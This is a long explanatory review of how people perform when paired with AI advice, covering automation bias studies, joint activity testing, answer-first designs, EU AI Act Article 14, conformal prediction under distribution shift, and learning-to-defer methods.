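Two years earlier, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan had found a similar loss among practising clinicians. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's acute respiratory failure. McKnight's Senior Living reports that they first assessed two written cases without AI to establish a baseline. They then saw six AI predictions, with or without explanations, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). Some of the predictions came from models that the team had deliberately trained to be biased, including one that rated pneumonia as very likely whenever the patient was 80 or older.

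*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account from the university by Malcom and Smith, reports that the 457 clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heat map showed which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, almost four times the gain from the reasonably accurate model without heat maps. Heat maps did not prevent this drop, even when they showed that the model had relied on something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

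The closest thing to a replication is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians with training in AI received advice from a language model. Half saw error-free recommendations and averaged 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy. The other half saw flawed ones and averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. This trial compared bad advice with good advice, while Jabbour's team compared each with no advice. Their results ranged from 2.9 points above the baseline with good advice to 11.3 below it with bad advice, a gap of 14.2 points. The close match is partly luck, because the tasks and scoring differed, but the loss appeared again with newer software and with doctors whose training had given them the chance to learn about AI's weaknesses.

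Results for experienced doctors were more encouraging in a larger experiment from August 2026. Orson Xu and colleagues gave nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, a tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students followed wrong advice more often than the physicians did.

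That result seems to conflict with the AI Frontiers commentary's claim that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Xu's findings fit the losses of Morey's participants reasonably well, since most were students, but they don't fit the losses of Jabbour's clinicians or the AI-trained physicians. Experience seems to protect some doctors on some tasks, but a hospital can't assume it will protect its own staff when they use its tool without testing the two together.

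### Joint activity testing

Morey, Rayo and Woods's laboratory has developed a method for this since 2020, called joint activity testing. In outline, a test runs as follows:

1. The testers choose cases of increasing difficulty from the work in question. They include cases on which the AI does well, cases on which it is mediocre and cases on which it is badly wrong.
2. People from the group that would use the tool judge these cases with the tool and without it. If the tool could take several forms, as with the nurses' predictions and annotations, the testers try each form.
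3. The testers score the joint result on every case.
4. They plot the scores against the difficulty of the cases. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls the plots joint performance graphs. A curve that drops steeply marks the point where the pair is brittle.
5. They keep the results for strong, mediocre and poor AI performance apart. The organisation then decides whether to accept the tool, reject it or pay for a redesign.

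Averaging the gain and the loss into one figure would discard information the organisation needs when conditions change. The midpoints of the nurses' results are a gain of 60% with the best predictions and a loss of 108% with the worst. If we assume for simplicity that every prediction is one or the other, nine good predictions in ten give an average gain of 43%. If a change in the patients leaves only six good predictions in ten, the average becomes a loss of 7%, and the ward would do better with the tool switched off. A hospital that keeps the two figures separate can work out that the tool causes a net loss when fewer than about 64% of predictions are good, and can monitor for that.

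A joint test requires recruited participants, careful planning and people who know how to design such experiments, whereas a developer can run an algorithm over thousands of stored cases overnight. The laboratory is building software and writing a simplified guide so that others can test early prototypes before changes to the AI become too expensive.

The researchers think testing with people is currently the only reliable way to predict how a pair will perform in the real world. They report that every technology they tested had looked impressive by itself, but that every joint test exposed significant weaknesses. They are describing their own method, which the university markets to industry. The university advertises predictions beyond the tested conditions, but the researchers are more careful in their commentary and write that no test before deployment can cover the variety of real situations.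 They add that patching each failure a test uncovers may introduce new weaknesses, so they want evaluations to focus on helping people recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If a prediction does harm by shaping the nurse's first impression, one remedy is to show it later. The nurse looks at the patient's data and enters a rating before she sees the prediction, then keeps her rating or changes it. Researchers call a step like this a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts automatic acceptance. The AI still advises the nurse, but her first rating is independent of its prediction.

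There is decent evidence that people defer to an AI more when they see its suggestion first. Xu's experiment found this in both physicians and laypeople. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that forcing functions reduced automation bias (the tendency to go along with a machine's output) more reliably than explanations did in one-off decisions. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task unaided.

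The remedy can also fail. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing function did not reduce the AI's influence. They were least effective for people who score low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. This could happen because a tired or uninterested person can enter any number to make the prediction appear, and such a rating doesn't guard against the AI's influence.

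*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, describes a trial in which 70 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up for diagnosis. In one group, the physicians could use the AI from the start. In the other, they first wrote down their own diagnoses and next steps, using ordinary references such as medical databases, and then pasted them into the system along with the case. The AI replied with its own assessment and a table of where the two agreed and disagreed, and the physicians then submitted a final answer.

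| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician with ordinary references only | 75% | not compared |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | not compared |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which a physician would act on, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9%. The 57-second difference in time was not significant over all cases. However, six participants in the physician-first group had not followed the instructions, for instance by pasting in the case without their own answers. Without them, the physician-first average rose to 723 seconds, and the difference became significant at 92 seconds per case, or about an hour over forty cases.

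The trial provides little evidence about whether judging first protects against the AI's errors, because the researchers did not plant any in its advice. The AI alone scored well above the unaided physicians, so relying on it was usually the right policy, as it was before the shift in the worked example. Judging first takes time, and perhaps reduces accuracy somewhat, on every day that the AI works well, while any benefit comes on the days when it doesn't. This trial can't show how large that benefit is. Measuring it would take a joint test that included cases with bad predictions.

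Physicians who committed to an answer first were still willing to change it. Fourteen of the 43 in that group never discussed a case with the AI, yet all fourteen changed answers after reading its assessment. Across the group, scores on the actionable decisions rose in 52 cases after the physicians saw the AI's view and fell in 12, so a person who has written down a better answer can still give it up. When staff answer first, a hospital can store their initial and final answers, count how often they abandon a correct judgement, and notice when that number starts to rise. It has no such record if staff see the prediction first.

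Having the clinician answer first can also bias the AI. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases, half from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, and in 3% when the AI had. The physician's answer sometimes influenced the model even though it had been instructed to disregard that answer. A physician could easily mistake the repeated diagnoses for an independent second opinion. In principle, the software can easily avoid this by producing the AI's assessment from the case alone and showing it after the physician has answered. The early-warning tool in the nurses' experiment worked from patient data, so a hospital could show its prediction later without this risk.

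The harder problem with a tool of that kind is the number of predictions. A ward buys an early-warning system partly to draw attention to patients nobody is looking at, and a nurse who watches dozens of patients can't rate each one before every new prediction. She could instead rate only the patients she is about to see anyway, or a random sample each shift. The sample would not protect the other patients, but it would show whether nurses and the tool still disagree about as often as they used to.

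### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written human oversight into law. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of the AI Act's provision as amended to July 2026, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

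- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

None of this applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article takes effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set these dates. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives medical devices as an example of the second group, so the later date would probably apply to an early-warning tool sold as a medical device.

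Morey, Rayo and Woods object that Article 14, like NIST's risk management framework, calls for human oversight but does not examine how AI shapes human decisions. This is slightly unfair, since the article mentions automation bias, especially with systems that give recommendations. But it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, and awareness seems to be weak protection, since the AI-trained physicians in the 2025 trial still did worse with flawed advice. Being able to override the system also does little for a nurse who can't tell a misleading prediction from a good one. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how well people and the system perform together. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists such measurement as one of the researchers' two minimum requirements for deploying AI where lives depend on it.

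The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Because they all start from the system's match, a misleading match could sway them all.

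The Act also divides the work unevenly between the company that provides a system and the organisation that deploys it. Laux and Ruschemeier examine this asymmetry in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* and note that the provider must enable awareness of automation bias. But the hospital decides how many patients each nurse watches and how much time they have to form their own view.

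## AI advice on data unlike the training data

The nurses did worse when a prediction misled them, but the experiment did not vary the reason for the bad prediction. An AI may be wrong about one odd patient on a familiar ward, or it may be wrong because the whole ward differs from its training data. An early experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, varied whether the test cases resembled the training data. They argued that most earlier experiments favored the AI, because researchers usually split a dataset at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other, so every test case resembles the training data. Such cases are called in-distribution, and cases that differ from the training data are called out-of-distribution.

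### Young defendants and short biographies

The team used three tasks. People predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date, predicted whether a defendant would offend again within two years, and used a short online biography to guess which of five professions a person had. For each task, the researchers trained a simple model on only one range of ages or text lengths and kept cases outside that range as unfamiliar ones.

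| Task | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | People alone, familiar → unfamiliar | AI alone, familiar → unfamiliar | Pair compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | Aged 25 or over | Under 25 | 60.9% → 55.9% | 68.4% → 55.0% | Worse → about level |
| Reoffending | Aged 26 or over | Under 26 | 60.0% → 54.5% | 65.5% → 56.1% | Worse → about level |
| Profession | 281 characters or more | Shorter | 63.5% → 68.4% | 84.1% → 76.6% | Worse → still worse, by less |

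The team chose the dividing lines that reduced the AI's accuracy most, so the size of these drops is a poor guide to how large a shift to expect elsewhere.

The team recruited 1,296 participants for each task through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants were in six groups of 216, and each person judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group worked without any AI, and two saw the AI's reasoning during training but then judged alone. Only the other three were advice pairings, in which participants saw the AI's predictions while they judged.

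On familiar cases, every advice group scored below the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, the gap narrowed in nearly every group. Two of the three advice groups in the pretrial task scored slightly above the AI, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

### Did people help more, or did the AI get worse?

The gap between a pair and its AI can close because the AI loses accuracy or because the person contributes more. The scores of people working alone help distinguish these causes. In the profession task, the AI's lead over people working alone shrank by 12.4 points, 7.5 from the AI's decline and 4.9 from people doing better on short biographies. In the two defendant tasks, people working alone did worse on the unfamiliar cases, by 5 and 5.5 points, and the AI's lead shrank only because the AI fell further, by 13.4 and 9.4 points. In the pretrial task, the narrower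 gap came with worse decisions, since the groups given AI advice were significantly less accurate on young defendants than on older ones.

Some evidence suggests that people also contributed more. In the pretrial task, participants agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often when the defendant was young. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people may be better at spotting the AI's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. But the same pattern appeared in the group that never saw a prediction and so could not have spotted the AI's mistakes. For that group, "agreement" only means that the person and the AI gave the same answer. A simpler explanation is that the AI's errors on young defendants overlapped less with people's own errors.

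People lost part of that benefit when they saw the advice. For young defendants, all three advice groups gave the AI's wrong answers significantly more often than people working alone did. The nurses lost an advantage in the same way. Advice improved accuracy in the profession task, where the AI was far better than the participants, but made no significant difference to accuracy in either defendant task.

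Two features of the experiment limit these conclusions. First, the participants were not judges, and judges might have used the advice differently. Second, guessing would have scored 50% in the defendant tasks, so a person has little to gain from an AI that is right 55% of the time.

### Explanations that people can explore

Liu and colleagues also tested whether making the AI's explanations interactive would help. The ordinary explanations coloured the facts or words that influenced the prediction. The interactive ones let people change the case, for instance by moving a slider for the defendant's age or deleting a word from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed.

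The interactive version did not improve accuracy on familiar or unfamiliar cases, and did not make people less likely to accept wrong predictions. In the pretrial task, the group that had the interactive version throughout accepted wrong predictions most often, though not significantly more than the group with ordinary explanations. In both defendant tasks, people with the interactive version were more likely to call the AI's help useful. They also spent longer, about 12 minutes compared with 7 in the other groups.

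The explanations seem to have changed what people paid attention to. When asked which facts had most influenced their decisions in the pretrial task, people with interactive explanations named age and type of offence more often. They named prior convictions less often, although these were among the three best predictors. In the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often. The researchers worry that exploring the model reinforced existing biases, though they note that race correlated with the outcome in that dataset.

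In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received AI advice with different amounts of detail. They followed good advice or rejected bad advice in 61.8% of cases with the plainest display and 66.9% with the richest. All of the detectable gain came from following correct advice more often. Across all displays, people overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%. A richer display could therefore do harm once a shift in the data makes the advice worse.

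An explanation of this kind describes how the model arrives at its output, but doesn't establish that the pattern still holds for the case at hand. The age slider could produce a prediction for a 19-year-old as readily as for a 40-year-old, even though the model had trained on nobody under 25. Each profile included the defendant's age, so one sentence stating the age range of the training data would have let participants identify every defendant outside that range. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that future interfaces could indicate how closely a case resembles the training data.

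### Conformal prediction

Another approach is to show how uncertain the AI is. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, built so that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Here is a simple version with invented numbers, for a program that diagnoses breathing problems:

1. Collect 99 past cases with known diagnoses that the program did not train on. These are the calibration cases.
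2. Give each case a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the program assigned to the right diagnosis. A high score means that the program did badly.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cutoff. In general, with n cases and an allowed miss rate α, the cutoff is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be 0.8 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. If the program gives pneumonia 55%, heart failure 30% and chronic lung disease 15%, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

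A poor model produces larger sets of diagnoses, but the method still works because it relies only on ranking. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, the score for the right diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90.

If the hospital starts to receive a different kind of patient, the program might give the right diagnosis a probability below 20% in 35 cases out of 100, up from 10. With the cutoff still at 0.8, the sets would then contain the right diagnosis only 65% of the time, while the screen still shows 90%. The sets may not get larger, so doctors may have no warning of the change. For example, if the program gives a heart-failure patient an 85% probability of pneumonia and 10% of heart failure, the set contains only pneumonia, and the program appears certain of the wrong diagnosis.

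Prediction sets can also contain the right answer as often as promised on average, yet miss it on unfamiliar cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has memorised 90% of the cases it will meet and learned nothing that helps with the rest. Its sets can reach a 90% target by including the right answer for every memorised case and for none of the unfamiliar ones.

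Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured how the COVID-19 pandemic affected conformal prediction sets in eight supply-chain tasks. The models were trained on data from before February 2020 and tested on data from after July 2020. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 in another. In the worst tasks the models became more confident as they failed, as in the pneumonia example. Standard tests for changed data detected a change in all eight tasks, but the strength of the signal had almost no relation to how far coverage fell.

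A more useful warning sign, which a developer can check before deployment, was heavy dependence on one input. In the three tasks that lost more than 70 points, a single input accounted for about half of the model's reliance on its inputs. But one task where a single input accounted for 43% lost almost nothing, and the check worked much less well for neural networks than for the decision-tree models in the main test.

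### People using prediction sets

In a randomised trial, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*) found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. The size of a conformal set varies from case to case, so it indicates how uncertain the model is.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested whether such sets help people label unfamiliar images. They recruited 600 people online to label ImageNet photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. Each person labelled four ordinary photographs and twelve that the team had heavily distorted with blur, snow or frost. A quarter of the participants saw no prediction, a quarter saw the model's top guess, a quarter saw its top ten guesses,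 and a quarter saw a conformal set with a 95% target. The top-one and top-ten displays also showed the model's confidence in each guess.

On distorted images that the model still found easy, the top guess worked best. People who saw it were right about 90% of the time, compared with 80% for those who saw sets. The order changed on distorted images that the model found hard:

| What people saw | Right label shown, images with smaller sets (about 30 labels) | People's accuracy | Right label shown, images with larger sets (about 91 labels) | People's accuracy |
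|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| Top guess | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Top ten guesses | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

On the images with smaller sets, people who saw a set did almost twice as well as people working alone. On the images with larger sets, they did no better than people working alone, but the other two displays made people do clearly worse. A list of 91 labels does little to help people find the answer, but it doesn't strongly suggest a wrong one. People did not seem to recognise this advantage, as they offered at the end to pay about the same for every display, between $1.70 and $1.84.

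These results come from only twenty hard images. Zhang and colleagues sorted images into easy and hard by how well the model's output matched the right label, so the model's top guess was bound to do badly on the hard ones. They suggest that withholding predictions may be better for the hardest unfamiliar images, but an organisation that doesn't yet know the right answers can't sort its cases this way.

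The larger limitation is that the sets in the image experiment mostly worked as intended. They contained the right label for 90% of the hard distorted images, close to the target, because they grew as the images got harder. In Lee's worst tasks, coverage collapsed. The image experiment suggests that when the right answer is missing from the set, many people may never look for it elsewhere. Among people who saw sets, 48% chose all their answers for distorted images from the set, while only 3% of people shown the top guess chose it every time.

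### Sets that adapt to a shift

Several newer methods try to preserve the guarantee when conditions change. Zhou and colleagues leave the old model unchanged and train a second one, called an audit model, to predict where the old model will fail. The organisation first finds the right answers for a small sample of cases from the new setting. It uses part of the sample to train the audit model on which cases the old model gets right, and the rest as fresh calibration cases. The new prediction sets are larger where the audit model predicts failure.

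In one test, the old model had learned to recognise tumours in tissue images from one hospital, and 10% of the new images came from another. Ordinary sets, recalibrated on the new mixture, reached 90% coverage on average but fell short on images where the old model was unreliable. The audited sets covered more of those images without growing much overall. The researchers tested the method with 200 to 2,000 labelled images and warn that the audit model may be poor when labels are very scarce. They leave shifts that continue to develop to future work.

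*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) deals with changes in the mix of subgroups. Its prediction sets reached their 95% coverage target in most of 100 simulated mixtures, while ordinary sets fell short in a significant number. In *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025) adapt the prediction sets of general image-text models to a new task, using a small labelled sample and the new unlabelled images. Both papers address whether the set contains the right answer, but that does not ensure that a person picks it, as the hard images showed.

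### What an interface can and cannot show

An interface can show a person that a case lies outside the range of the training data, such as a defendant older than any in that data. It can also show how uncertain the model's output is, and when and where somebody last checked that uncertainty against real outcomes. Software can use the same signals to pass unfamiliar cases to a person. But Lee's results show that a detected change may be harmless or disastrous, and that a model's confidence can rise as its accuracy falls. The interface may also fail to show concept shift.

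Even when a display is accurate, the person must decide how much weight to give it. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that the link between a coverage promise and a person's goals is unclear. A doctor has to decide about one patient, but a 90% promise describes an average over many. A fixed rule for weighing the human's and the AI's opinions may also fail on new kinds of data. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted rules for combining human and AI forecasts on some topics and tested them on a topic left out. Some rules transferred well and others did not, and it was hard to anticipate which would.

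The most direct way to tell whether advice has become unreliable in a new setting is to check it against correct answers from that setting, but some of those answers take a long time to get. A radiology department may be able to have 200 recent scans checked within days. A court that starts using a reoffending model on younger defendants has to wait two years to learn how many of the model's first predictions were right. Until then, the people using the advice need another way to judge it.

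## Models trained to hand cases to a person

In an advice pairing, a person has to weigh every recommendation, including those on cases unlike anything in the training data. With deferral, the AI decides some cases alone and hands the rest to a person, so the result depends heavily on which cases it hands over. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) uses online fraud detection as its example. Software screens thousands of purchases a day, and analysts have time to review perhaps 5% of them. Ideally, the software would pick the 5% on which an analyst helps most.

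### The reject option

The simplest rule is for the model to hand a person the cases it is unsure about. C. K. Chow studied this "reject option" in papers from 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and handing over a case carries a fixed penalty of c. If the model gives its top answer a probability of p, and that probability is accurate, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p. The model should hand over the case whenever 1 − p is greater than c. With c = 0.1, it hands over every case where it is less than 90% confident.

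This rule ignores who receives the case. Madras and colleagues (2018) objected that a person may be just as unreliable as the model on the cases that are hardest for the model. Suppose an analyst has time to review one more purchase. On purchase A, the model's confidence is 60% and the analyst would be right 60% of the time. On purchase B, the model's confidence is 80% and the analyst would be right 95% of the time. The reject option sends A to the analyst, which gains nothing, whereas sending B would raise the chance of a right answer by 15 percentage points. Madras and colleagues therefore proposed training the model to take the person's record into account, and called the approach learning to defer.

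### The joint loss and the ideal rule

The mathematics needs a few symbols:

- x is what the model receives about a case, such as the amount and time of a purchase.
- y is the right answer, h(x) is the model's answer and m is the person's answer.
- r(x) is the hand-over rule. It equals 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the model keeps it.
- I[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.
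- E[...] is the average over all cases.

The joint loss is then:

L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · I[h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) · I[m ≠ y] ]

r(x) is 0 when the model keeps a case and 1 when the case goes to the person, so only the mistakes of whichever one decides the case count toward L. L is therefore the error rate of the whole pair, and training adjusts h and r together to make it as small as possible.

The lowest possible error rate comes from this rule, where P(A | x) means the probability of A for a case like x:

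hand over x if P(m = y | x) ≥ the largest P(y = k | x) over all answers k

The left side is the person's chance of being right, and the right side is the probability of the most likely answer, which is also the best possible model's chance of being right. A person can beat even that model by knowing something missing from x, such as what the customer said on the phone.

In practice, nobody knows either probability, so the system has to estimate both. L is also awkward to minimise directly, because a count of mistakes jumps from one whole number to the next instead of changing smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) found a smooth substitute that leads to the same ideal rule. It treats "hand over" as one more possible answer, so that a model with K ordinary answers produces K + 1 probabilities. If q(y) is the probability it gives to the right answer and q(hand over) is the probability it gives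 to handing over, the loss on one training case is:

−log q(y) − I[m = y] · log q(hand over)

The first term rewards the model for putting probability on the right answer. The second rewards it for handing a training case to the person, but only if the person got that case right.

Suppose that 70% of purchases of a certain kind are legitimate and 30% are fraudulent, and that the analyst judges 80% of them correctly. The loss is lowest when the model divides its probability in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.8, which gives 39% to "legitimate", 17% to "fraudulent" and 44% to "hand over". "Hand over" has the highest probability, so the model passes the purchase to the analyst. If the analyst were right only 60% of the time, "legitimate" would get 44% and "hand over" 37.5%, so the model would classify the purchase as legitimate.

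Both methods learn from the person's answers to all the training cases, which Leitão and colleagues consider a serious obstacle. Analysts who have time for only 5% of purchases can't review the rest to produce training data. Records from an existing hand-over system don't solve the problem, because they contain the analysts' answers only for cases that were hard for the old model. Mozannar and Sontag suggested filling in missing answers with a model of the person, but Leitão and colleagues reply that this fails when the answered cases differ systematically from the unanswered ones. The right answer can also be missing, because a shop that declines a purchase doesn't find out whether it was fraudulent. So when fraudsters change their methods, the organisation can't simply retrain the system on data from daily use.

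### Why the model specialises

In the joint loss, the factor (1 − r(x)) is zero for every case that goes to the person, so the model's mistakes on those cases do not add to the loss. If the model can't be good at everything, training will therefore improve it on the cases it keeps, even if it gets worse on the ones it hands over.

*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that has to separate customers who would respond to a promotion from those who would not. The model can draw only one straight line through a plot of the customers, and no single line fully separates the two groups. If the model is trained alone, it learns a compromise line, and a hand-over rule trained afterwards may send every customer to a human expert. If the model and the rule are trained together, the rule can send the customers in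 one half of the plot to the expert, and the model can learn a line that works well for the other half.

Their experiments scored each arrangement by its good decisions minus a penalty for every decision a person made. On one set of pictures with simulated people, training the model together with the rule for handing over cases scored 423. Training them one after the other scored 379, the model alone scored 376 and the people alone scored 341. The advantage of joint training was smaller on a dataset with recorded answers from real crowd workers, where it scored 79.2 and separate training scored 77.1. When the researchers gave the model a larger network, the scores were almost equal, at 86.4 for joint training and 86.3 for separate training, because a more capable model gains less from specialising.

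Leitão and colleagues argue that specialisation makes the model useless on the cases it was trained to hand to a person. Fraud analysts normally see the model's score as one piece of evidence, but a specialised model's score on these cases isn't worth consulting. The system also becomes brittle in a new way, because the model can't handle these cases when analysts are unavailable.

In an invented example, a specialised model keeps 80% of cases and gets 98% of them right, then hands the hard 20% to a person, who gets 75% of them right. Their combined accuracy is 93.4%. If nobody is available one day and the model has to guess on the hard cases, getting half of them right, accuracy falls to 88.4%. A generalist model that gets 97% of the easy cases and 70% of the hard ones right would reach 92.6% with the person's help and 91.6% without it. Specialising therefore gains 0.8 points on a normal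 day and loses 3.2 points on a day without people, so it gives higher average accuracy if such days are rarer than one in five. An organisation that can't tolerate the drop on those days may still prefer the generalist.

The argument doesn't apply equally to every method. The form that Madras and colleagues introduced stops the model from learning on cases it gives away. In the substitute loss above, the term for the right answer applies to every case, so the model keeps learning from cases that go to the person. Mozannar and Sontag also let a designer reduce the weight of that term on cases the person gets right, which should make the model specialise more. Leitão and colleagues recommend training the model first and the hand-over rule afterwards. They did not test this, but Gao and colleagues' separate training follows the same order. Its scores suggest that training in this order lowers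 performance a lot with a small model and slightly with a bigger one.

### How hand-over fails when conditions change

The ideal rule compares how well the model and the person would do on a case, and both are estimated from past data. A model that stays confident on unfamiliar inputs, as some of Lee's supply-chain models did, keeps cases that it should hand over. Gao and colleagues point out that the hand-over rule is also a learned model, trained on the same records, so its estimate of who would do better is unreliable on the same inputs. An unfamiliar case can therefore cause both the model and the rule meant to catch its errors to fail.

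A model's estimate of how well a person performs can become wrong even when the inputs don't change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites an experiment in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients (their specificity) in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The estimate can also become wrong when a colleague with different strengths takes over the shift, because the system would continue to hand over cases that suited the previous person.

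A shortage of people causes problems even when both estimates are right, because the ideal rule is applied to one case at a time and has no term for how many cases people can handle. Leitão and colleagues note that if one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, current methods would send that analyst every case.

Continuing the example, suppose that conditions change and the specialised model's confidence stays the same:

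| | Model keeps | Model right on those | Person gets | Person right on those | Pair right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 80% | 98% | 20% | 75% | 93.4% |
| After the shift, confidence unchanged | 80% | 68% | 20% | 75% | 69.4% |
| After the shift, with a working shift detector | 30% | 90% | 70% | 80% | 83.0% |

Without a detector, the analysts receive as many cases as before and get as many right. They have no sign that the pair has lost 24 points, because all the new errors are in cases they never see. A detector that sends unfamiliar cases to the analysts recovers more than half of the loss. The analysts' accuracy rises to 80% because some of the extra cases, though unfamiliar to the model, are fairly easy for a person.

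With the detector, people handle 700 of every 1,000 cases instead of 200, which is 3.5 times as much work. If they can handle only 400 and the model answers the other 300 as badly as it did without the detector, the pair gets about 75% right. Much of the detector's benefit therefore depends on spare human capacity. A deployed system can run out of it, as happened in San Francisco when robotaxis' requests overwhelmed their remote helpers during a blackout.

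### Sending unfamiliar cases to people

Gao and colleagues built a detector of this kind that runs before the hand-over rule. It learns a boundary around the training data. Cases outside the boundary go straight to a person, and the rest go through the usual comparison. The designer can adjust how strict the boundary is using a small set of cases from the new conditions whose outcomes are known.

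They first tried it on simulated data in which one of two input values moved increasingly far from its training range. At the smallest shift, the system scored 5,253 with the detector and 5,322 without it, a difference too small to matter. At the largest shift, it scored 2,978 with the detector and 2,654 without. The simulated people scored only 1,821 when they handled every case. So even people who do worse than the model on average can be worth consulting on the cases least like its training data.

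In a second test, the model trained on handwritten digits and then had to read house numbers in street photographs. With a small charge for human decisions, the scores were as follows:

| Who decided | Score on the house numbers |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 6,083 |
| Hand-over rule without the detector | 19,912 |
| Hand-over rule with the detector | 43,066 |
| People alone | 43,066 |

The last two scores match because the system with the detector sent every case to people. When the shift ran the other way, from house numbers to handwritten digits, the model performed much better and the detector made almost no difference.

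A third test used recorded answers from five crowd workers who had labelled sentences from biomedical papers. The researchers split the data so that the test sentences differed from the training sentences. When they used 30% of the data for training, people alone scored 425, the model alone 347 and the hand-over rule 327. The rule did worse than either alone because it no longer sorted cases correctly between people and the model. With the detector, the system again sent everything to people and scored 425.

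In the two harder tests, the detector in effect switched the model off. After a severe shift, this is much better than letting the model decide, but it helps only an organisation with enough people to do all the work. The simulated tests also assumed that people would perform as well after the shift as before it. Gao and colleagues support this assumption with evidence that people, even four-year-old children, recognise unfamiliar images better than AI models do. Newer models have closed much of that gap.

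The detector also checks only the inputs, so it misses concept shift, such as when fraudsters begin to imitate the purchases of ordinary customers. But a harmless change in the data could send people many cases that the model would have answered correctly.

### When someone else takes over

A hand-over rule fitted to one doctor may serve the next doctor badly. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, train the rule on many people, so that it can adjust to someone new. It works in four steps:

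1. The new person answers a small sample of cases with known answers. A radiologist could diagnose a few old scans before the shift begins.
2. The software turns the sample into a numerical summary of that person's strengths and weaknesses.
3. For each new case, the rule uses the summary to estimate the chance that this particular person would be right.
4. The system compares that estimate with the model's confidence and keeps the case or hands it over.

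One version gives more weight to sample cases that resemble the new case. A doctor who is mediocre overall but good at one kind of scan will then receive scans of that kind.

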